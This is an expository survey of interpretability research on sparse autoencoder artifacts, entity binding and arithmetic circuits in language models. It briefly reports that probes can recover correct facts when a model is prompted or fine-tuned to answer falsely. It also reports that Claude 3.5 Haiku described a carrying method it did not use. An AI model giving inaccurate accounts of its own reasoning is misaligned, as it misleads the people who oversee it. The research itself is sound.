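In GPT-2, w is 0.97. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries reproduced the component almost perfectly but missed about 14% of the remaining variance. The total FVU was thus 0.03 × 0.14 ≈ 0.004, which looks excellent because it means 99.6% of the total variance was explained. The contrast was most extreme in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the component.

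Massive activations also distort measures of which latents are important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when each was removed. In GPT-2, the top 50 recurred in other training runs far less often than latents chosen at random. Many of them are the partly aligned latents that jointly reproduce the first component. Their parts outside that component cancel, so removing one latent leaves an error in directions that affect the model's output. In four models, removing only the latent's part outside the component caused at least 88% of the increase in loss from removing the whole latent. A high rank can therefore reflect how the dictionary happened to split the component rather than anything the model computes.

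On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in several dictionaries were at least partly aligned with the component, which left almost none for the token's content. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that only 13% of the latents in its standard dictionary mainly encoded a vector's direction. The rest mainly encoded its length and were active mostly on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. A quarter of tokens is too many for all of them to have massive activations, which suggests that ordinary differences in length also use up a dictionary's capacity.

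Coordinates that are large on every token can leave much of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary unused, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these "outlier features" occupy different coordinates from massive activations in two LLaMA2 models. If the average activation is large compared with the variation around it, any latent that initially points in the opposite direction to the average gets a negative input on every token and never becomes active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio of the average to the variation predicted the share of these dead latents at the start of training, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. Training can revive them once it has moved the dictionary's bias close to the average, but this takes very long when the ratio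 is high.

Developers often avoid massive activations by excluding the tokens that have them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, excludes beginning-of-sequence tokens from training. This works only if no other tokens have massive activations. According to Delisle and Tan, excluding the first position reduced the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For public Qwen dictionaries, removing the longest 0.8% of vectors from the evaluation worked much better. The error outside the component was about 100 times the reported error with these vectors included, and almost equal to it without them.

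OpenAI trained its GPT-2 dictionaries on all tokens but rescaled each vector to the same length, which has a similar effect. However, a dictionary trained without sink tokens cannot describe how the model forms a sink, and one trained on rescaled vectors does not represent their original lengths.

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the component from every activation, training the dictionary on the rest, and adding the exact component back to the reconstruction. In the most affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the component fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Massive activations therefore explain much of the instability among the top-ranked latents, but only a small part of what most dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

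Changing the model can also solve the problem. In a DINOv2 model without registers, the first component held 96% of the variance among patch tokens, and a dictionary's error outside that component was 26 times its total error. Adding registers, trained or untrained, reduced the component's share to about 4% and made the two errors nearly equal. Dictionaries should benefit similarly in gated language models, unless residual sinks like those in GPT-OSS dominate the variance instead.

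## How models bind entities to attributes

After reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome.", a language model can answer where Bob lives. To do this, it has to represent the people, the cities, and which city belongs to which person. Researchers call this last part binding. In the best-studied cases, models bind words that belong together by adding a marker to their vectors. Some dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B may do something similar for the topics of a text, but the evidence for this is weaker.

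### Why a latent for each pair would not work

Latents for "Alice", "Bob", "Paris" and "Rome" could be active in the same text whether Alice lives in Paris or in Rome, so a list of these latents doesn't show who lives where. Giving each pair its own latent, such as "Alice lives in Paris", would take a million latents for a thousand names and a thousand cities, and that covers only one relation. Models can also answer questions about pairs that never occurred in training, so no fixed direction for such a pair could exist. The model has to build its representation of a pair from reusable parts as it processes the text.

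### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts in which, for example, Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract binding ID and adds a vector for this ID to both members of the pair:

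activation at the entity = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Here f stands for the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and b for the binding vector. The number k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the attribute whose binding vector matches Bob's.

If this is right, the activation at "France" contains only the country and the ID of the first pair. Replacing it with the activation at the first country in another text, say Japan, should make the model answer Tokyo for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. LLaMA 30B behaved this way, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorisability. When they replaced the activations at both the first person and the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person and had almost no preference between the answers for the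 old one.

The matching should also not depend on token position. LLaMA represents position only inside attention, so the researchers could move an activation to another position without changing the vector. They gradually moved the two people's activations past each other until they had swapped places. The model's answers barely changed, although they would have switched if the model had matched people and countries by position. Moving the countries' activations had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about.

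### Switching the IDs

Feng and Steinhardt could not measure the binding vectors themselves, because adding a constant to every binding vector and subtracting it from every content vector would give the same activations. But they could measure the difference between two binding vectors:

Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They estimated it by averaging the activations at the second attribute over many texts and subtracting the average activation at the first attribute. Any country can appear in either place, so the differences between countries average out.

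In the example of Alice and Bob, adding Δ_A at "Paris" changes its ID from 0 to 1, and subtracting Δ_A at "Rome" changes its ID from 1 to 0. Adding and subtracting a difference Δ_E switches the people's IDs in the same way. The table shows the IDs after each change and the answers they imply.

| | Original | Cities switched | People switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID of Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
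| ID of Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ID of Paris | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ID of Rome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Where Alice lives | Paris | Rome | Rome | Paris |
| Where Bob lives | Rome | Paris | Paris | Rome |

The results matched these predictions. With the original pairs counted as correct, the model was at least 99% accurate when its activations were left unchanged. Accuracy fell to 3% or less when the researchers switched only the attributes or only the entities, and returned to at least 97% when they switched both. This recovery is strong evidence for the predictions, because two changes that merely damaged the activations would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

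Binding vectors seem to form a continuous subspace rather than a fixed set of labels. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two entity-attribute pairs' binding IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave the pairs new binding vectors, made by combining measured differences in various proportions. The model confused the pairs when their new vectors were close together but not when they were far apart, even for combinations that never occur naturally.

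Different tasks seem to share this subspace. On texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the task's own binding vectors gave 88% accuracy. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random ones gave 31%. Vectors from short biographies, where the attributes were several tokens long, gave only 47%. The mechanism was more reliable in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model bound entities and attributes in a different way.

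### Reading facts from the binding subspace

Researchers who know the binding subspace can read from the activations which words the model treats as belonging together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried this on Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Linear probes identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. For each country, occupation or food, the method then picks the name with the most similar binding vector and outputs a statement such as "LivesIn(Alice, Laos)". The method can produce a very large number of statements without a separate probe for each.

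To find the subspace, the researchers erased the binding in texts with two pairs, so that the model could only guess. They then looked for changes that would restore it. Let x be a change to the entities' activations, y a change to the attributes' activations, and F(x, y) the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. With no change, F is 0.5. Changing only the entities does not help, because the attributes still look alike. The matrix of second derivatives

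H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

therefore picks out pairs of directions that restore the binding together. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap the bindings of any two of three people, although the researchers had computed H from texts with only two.

The probes' score is the number of statements in both their output and the true set, divided by the number in either. The probes scored 0.99 on simple templates, 0.90 on short stories and 0.78 on Spanish translations of the stories. Asking the model directly scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78 on the same three tasks. The probes scored only 0.33 on the templates when they used a random 50-dimensional subspace.

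When a prompt or fine-tuning made the model answer wrongly, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text, the model's answers scored 0.49 on the templates, while the probes scored 0.99. In a version fine-tuned to give wrong answers in Spanish, the model's answers scored 0 and the probes 0.68. The model had therefore kept much of the correct binding even when its answers contradicted it. But these texts described only two people, with three facts about each. In a text with three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

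### IDs from the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a model assigns an ID to each new pair based on the order in which the text mentions things. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven items in labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H, and asked what one of the boxes held. In layer 8, the activations at a box's label varied along one direction according to the box's place in the list. Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed it to "map". Further steps sometimes repeated or skipped an item, because each place in the list corresponds to a range of values along the direction.

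This ordering ID tracks the order of the boxes, not simply the token's position. Filler words at the start of the text move every later token but leave the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The ordering ID also hardly depends on whether the text relates the items to each other. It was nearly as clear in texts that mentioned an apple and a box without saying that the apple was in the box. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, and the model binds items by matching their places in the order.

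This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position does not matter. They moved the activations after the model had already computed them, so their experiment shows that the model can match IDs without positions, but not how it assigned the IDs.

One number is not enough if a text gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that gave each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five dimensions were enough to read off two numbers for each place name, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a grid. If Sean comes first and Jose second, and each person's birthplace comes before their current home, Jose's current home is in cell (2, 2).

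To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions by example, such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is Sean's current home. The example supplies the relation's number, and "Jose" supplies the person's number. Shifting the relation number at the example made the answer for the original relation less likely and the answer for the next one more likely. Disturbing the grid's dimensions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise finds that language models address facts by their order of mention.

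### Lookbacks

Matching IDs requires moving information between tokens, which attention does. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes the mechanism in three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model copies an ordering ID to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may use later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model uses that information. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload.

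The model does this lookup twice to answer a question. It first uses the IDs of the character and the container to find the ID of the drink, then uses that ID to find the drink itself. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because it processes the facts before it reaches the question. It can store addresses next to the facts and later look up only the fact the question requires.

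An experiment on Llama-3-70B distinguished a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In another story, with the characters and containers in the opposite order, the correct answer was the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of this other story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, so by then the activation encoded the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was not the correct answer to either story. At that stage, the activation must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

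### Where order fails

Most of these experiments used only a few pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that order was reliable only near the beginning and end of a list, and that the models combined it with two other mechanisms.

A pair of short texts shows the difference:

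- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the alternative text into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. Under the positional mechanism, the activation encodes "the second group", so the answer should become jam, which Joe loves in the second group of the original. Under the lexical mechanism, it encodes "whatever belongs to Ann", so the answer should be ale. Under what they call the reflexive mechanism, it already points to "pie", so the answer should be pie.

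A model needs the reflexive mechanism because it reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can collect information about Tim, but the earlier token "Tim" cannot collect information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot look for a token marked with "tea" to find "Tim". It first has to use "tea" to obtain a pointer to "Tim". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers copied an activation from another text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" until they copied the activation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

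In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the correct position, so the model still knew roughly where to look. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the score of the answer in group i with a sum of three terms:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on the group p that the positional mechanism selects. The brackets equal 1 for the group l or r that the lexical or reflexive mechanism selects, and 0 otherwise. The weights for these two mechanisms depend on the group. The width σ of the bell curve is largest in the middle of the list. The positional score of a group next to p is 14% of the maximum if σ is half a group, and 95% if σ is three groups, so a wide curve barely distinguishes neighbouring groups.

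The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 on average against the model's actual probabilities, on a measure that is 1 for identical distributions. A model with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely. The reflexive mechanism mattered much more than the lexical one when the answer was the first word of its group, and much less when it was the last.

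Spreading the list through 10,000 tokens of unrelated text weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. In the first half of the list, only the first group still had clear positional information. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### When the facts change

The facts in a text can also change, as when an object moves from one box to another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found no consistent representation of an updated list of every box's contents in the final token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B. This fits the lookback account, in which the information stays at earlier tokens until a question requires it.

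Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small group of attention heads that passes binding information forward and uses the updated binding when the question names the entity. Gemma and Llama models both had such a circuit, but in Gemma the binding appeared in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in Llama it was mainly in the keys. A method for finding bindings in one family of models may therefore need changes before it works in another.

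### Dense latents that follow the topic

Unlike the studies above, Sun and colleagues started from sparse dictionaries, and they came to binding while trying to explain dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Some latents in the middle layers were active over long runs of consecutive tokens, and their meaning seemed to change from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, while the latent with the opposite direction was active on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the two latents were active on health care and a press conference, respectively. Sun and colleagues call such latents "context-binding" and suggest that they may work like registers that track which of a text's main ideas is currently active.

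To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, the researchers took texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages where each latent of a pair was active. Gemma then continued each text once normally, once steered towards the first latent and once steered towards the second. To steer the model, the researchers removed the pair's directions from the last token's activation and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's passages, more like the second's, or unclear.

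They counted how often steering flipped the judgement from that of the normal continuation, and what share of these flips went in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, the steered continuations would just be new random samples, and about half of the flips would go in the intended direction. The share was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for a pair in layer 12, both above the 75% cutoff for the context-binding class. These are among the best results from many pairs, so chance probably inflates them somewhat, but they are far enough above 50% to suggest a real effect.

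Sun and colleagues then replaced the passages from the same text with passages from other texts that activated the same latents. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. If the latents had a fixed and recognisable meaning, passages from other texts should have worked almost as well.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the flips. A continuation usually stays on the topics of its own text, so it will resemble passages from that text more than passages from other texts, whatever the latents represent. The flip rate avoids this problem because both sets of passages come from the same text.

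Another possible explanation of the results is that each direction represents one abstract property that nobody has named, such as the difference between background information and current events. In a text about a casino, facts about the casino might be background, and the search for a buyer might be a current event. Steering towards "background" would then produce more casino facts, and a judge who saw passages from other texts would struggle to see what they had in common. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Either explanation would predict their results for latent 7541. When they asked a language model to explain this latent, passages from a single text led to specific descriptions, such as a particular book series, while passages from several texts led to vague ones, such as lists of related items.

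Changing the order of the topics in a text could distinguish these two explanations. The topics should switch latents if the model assigns the directions by order of mention, as it does with ordering IDs, but each topic should mostly keep its latent if the latents represent an abstract property.

No one has shown that the context-binding latents are related to binding IDs. Binding IDs connect particular words, such as a name and a city, while the latents stay active over whole passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B gathers binding information at the last token in layers 16 to 18. Some of the context-binding latents are in layers 16 and 17, but so are many unrelated signals. A direct test would measure how much the latents' directions overlap with the binding subspace and check whether removing the latents makes the model match entities with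 the wrong attributes.

### Dense or sparse

An activation with a binding ID can be described in few parts. At "Rome", for example, the parts are "Rome" and "second pair", and in the simplest experiments the second part needs only a few dimensions. But those dimensions are used at every name and attribute, so latents for them would probably be active far more often than a latent for any particular city. Most of the experiments used artificial texts full of names and attributes, so they do not show whether such latents would pass the 10% threshold in ordinary text.

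Whether a dictionary has dense latents also depends on how it divides the information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains sparse autoencoders in terms of tensor products, which combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence. It tests whether latents match combinations such as "actor" as the subject. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, a dictionary could have one rarely active latent for each of the 10,000 combinations. Or it could have 1,000 latents for the words and 10 for the roles, with each role latent active whenever any word filled that role. For the same model, the first dictionary would have no dense latents and the second might have several.

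In both dictionaries, a latent for "second person mentioned" would have a fixed meaning but would refer to Bob in one text and Jose in another. Binding is therefore best described as sparse in a basis that depends on context. A few IDs are enough within a text, but what each one stands for depends on that text. Latents are usually labelled by finding what the passages that activate them have in common. This works badly here because those passages may share only an entity's position in an order. Context also affects ordinary latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many previously active latents.

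Even a dictionary with perfect latents for every ID would only partly explain why the model answers "Rome". The model also gives this answer because an attention head matched Bob's ID with Rome's, and circuit graphs that hold attention fixed leave out this step.

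## Arithmetic as many small heuristics

A computation can be hard to explain briefly even if each of its parts is simple, because a single answer may depend on too many of them. When a language model completes "226 − 68 =", hundreds of neurons each slightly raise the scores of some plausible numbers, and 158 stands out only when these contributions are added together. Most of these neurons respond only to certain problems, such as subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Other researchers explain the same ability by representing numbers as angles on a few circles, so it is unclear how many parts the computation has.

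### Finding the neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The problems combined two whole numbers up to 300 with one of the four basic operations, and every number, including the answer, was a single token. Llama3-8B, their main example, got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. The researchers used only problems the model solved to find the parts that produce correct answers.

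They ran the model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely. Few attention heads mattered. Six were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads, shared by all four operations, copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final token. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then compute the answer there. Linear probes could read the answer reliably only at that token and only from layer 16 onwards.

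The researchers then repeated the test for single neurons in these MLPs. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the others at their average values. The model still favoured the correct answers. Across 16 layers, they kept 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were unique to it.

### Five kinds of heuristic

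A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers and used the unembedding matrix to see which answers its vector promotes. They found five kinds of pattern, which they call heuristics.

| Kind | What the neuron responds to or promotes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or result within an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
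| Modulus | A number or result with a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or result with certain digits | Results with 5 as the tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Two equal numbers | In subtraction, promotes 0 |
| Several results | A few unrelated results, only in division | Promotes 4, 5 and 7 |

Some neurons respond to a combination of both numbers and directly promote matching answers. Others respond to one number and write information that later layers use.

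To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers compared the set of problems that fit each heuristic with an equally large set on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the answer. A neuron matched a heuristic if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one. A broad pattern is more likely than a narrow one to meet this threshold by chance. For example, even numbers cover about half the problems, and two random halves overlap by about 50%, so a 60% overlap is weak evidence that a neuron detects even numbers.

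### How weak preferences add up

Suppose four kinds of neuron are active when a model computes 226 − 68. One kind promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes even numbers, a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the fourth promotes numbers with 5 as the tens digit. If each kind adds 1 to the scores of the numbers it promotes, 158 scores 4 and no other number scores more than 3. After the softmax, 158 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as each number that scores 3. With five neurons of each kind, its lead grows to 5, which makes it e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. Many weak neurons can therefore give the correct answer a high probability, even though no single neuron identifies it.

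Removing the neurons for the tens digit would leave 158, 168 and 178 tied in this example. A real model has more overlap between heuristics, so it often still finds the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic in Llama3-8B, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that heuristic applies to, and by less on other problems.

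They also chose neurons to switch off for each problem, based only on which heuristics fit its numbers and its answer. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer, or about 450 in total, brought accuracy close to zero. This shows that the labels can be used to predict which neurons a particular answer depends on, as well as to describe when the neurons are active.

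The labels are much less useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of heuristics did not cause the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly lower on these problems, which can only be found by adding up the actual contributions.

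The heuristics develop gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to 143,000. At each checkpoint, neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Removing the matching neurons always did far more damage than removing random heuristic neurons, so there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. But the model was already fairly good at arithmetic at the first checkpoint, relative to its final accuracy, so an earlier method could have disappeared before then. Pythia was also weak at arithmetic overall, with a final accuracy of 30% on addition and 4% on subtraction.

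### Numbers as sums of waves

Many of these heuristics are periodic. A neuron for even numbers responds to every second number, and one for a final digit of 5 responds to every tenth. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, therefore described addition in terms of waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7% accuracy, and read its predictions after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was rarely correct but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers refined it.

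The researchers then split each layer's scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 into waves of different periods. A wave with period T that peaks at the correct answer s gives the number n a score of

cos(2π(n − s)/T)

Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some with very long periods. The table shows how a few such waves can identify an answer, using equally strong waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

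| Distance from the answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short waves easily rule out neighbouring numbers, which the longest wave barely distinguishes from the answer. But a number that is off by 10 scores almost as well as the correct one. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-4's were multiples of 10. This is consistent with the models using waves but does not prove it, because failing to carry a one also gives an error of 10.

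Removing waves from GPT-2 XL is a better test. Removing the long waves from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention outputs lowered it to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing the long waves from attention or the short waves from the MLPs had almost no effect. But removing the short waves from both lowered accuracy to 27%, so the MLPs must still contribute to them.

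The waves come from pretraining. They are already present in the number-token embeddings of several pretrained models, but Zhou and colleagues did not find them in a GPT-2 XL trained only on addition. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when it learned addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with pretrained token embeddings and random weights everywhere else. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), waves can also appear in a model trained on addition from scratch, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

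### A helix and a clock

If a model represents numbers as waves, it can add them by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using numbers below 100. They described the activation for a number a with nine functions:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The researchers fitted the matrix C to the model's activations. The first function places the numbers along a line, and the others place them on four circles. One line and one circle together form a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

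To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and then inserted an activation for the original number. The actual activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, the helix's approximation raised it by 7.21, and an approximation from nine principal components raised it by 6.13. So the helix keeps most of the information used for addition. The helix did worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

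On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 lies at 216°, the same angle as 6, and 59 lies at 324°, the same angle as 9. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for a final digit of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

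The account leaves out how the MLPs add the angles. The researchers suspect that they use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but could not find these products in the model. The sum's helix also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### The exact version in small networks

The Clock algorithm works best on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit its discovery to Nanda and colleagues, who studied one-layer transformers trained on this task. In such a network, the score for a candidate answer c is roughly

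Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. If p is prime, this score is highest only at the correct remainder. The circles fit the task exactly, because the answer also returns to zero after p steps. Ordinary sums never wrap around, so a language model also needs to know roughly how large the answer is.

Even small networks do not all learn the same method. Some use an algorithm called "Pizza", in which an MLP turns cos(k(a + b)/2) into cos(k(a + b)) by numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding up many small terms. If each neuron supplies one of these terms, the neurons may look arbitrary when examined one at a time, even though a single formula describes them all. The large number of weak neurons in a language model is therefore not evidence against an underlying algorithm.

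### Tracing 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic used the latents of a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They checked what each latent responds to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found two main paths. In one, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a latent for sums near 92. In the other, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5.

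Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry the one from adding 6 and 9, because the rough estimate comes from the full numbers and already includes it. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the answer. If it were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is off by 10.

The latent for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because of how latents work. Before the activation function, a latent's value is a part that depends on the first number, plus a part that depends on the second, plus a constant. Let z(a, b) be this value. Then

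z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

Suppose a latent's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each digit. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a latent that is active for both of the first two must also be active for at least one of the others. It therefore can't single out sums of 5 in one step. It can detect one pair of digits, and a later latent can combine the latents for all pairs with the same result. Covering every pair of final digits would take up to 100 pair-detecting latents, or 55 if order doesn't matter.

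When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed, which supports the idea of separate paths. But the trace does not predict such changes in detail. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final digit of 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

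When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its output described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

### Dates, word problems and code

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses this addition table when a text contains no explicit sum. For example, the latent for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal first published in 1960, where the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

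Llama-3.1-8B similarly uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, although it represents the months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. It uses the same waves for this as for plain addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 and none with a period of 12.

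To test this, the researchers took the part of the activation that represents the result and copied it between different kinds of questions. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying it from a month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, and sometimes 114. This may be because numbers that are 100 apart fall at the same point on every circle in the table of waves with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months.

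This test also showed that in many of its wrong answers, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. In 63% of the tests with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the copied activation still gave the correct sum. This fits a later result from Todd and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B was always right when the sum was 12 or less but only 36.3% accurate over sums up to 96. After fine-tuning on the task, the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 became clearer, so training improved the existing method.

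Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons form groups, each of which handles one period. Twenty-eight is far fewer than the 3,200 neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study, but that count includes neurons in later layers that turn the sum into an answer. The evidence that these circles control the answer also has a gap, because changing the circles changed the month only when the researchers made them ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete.

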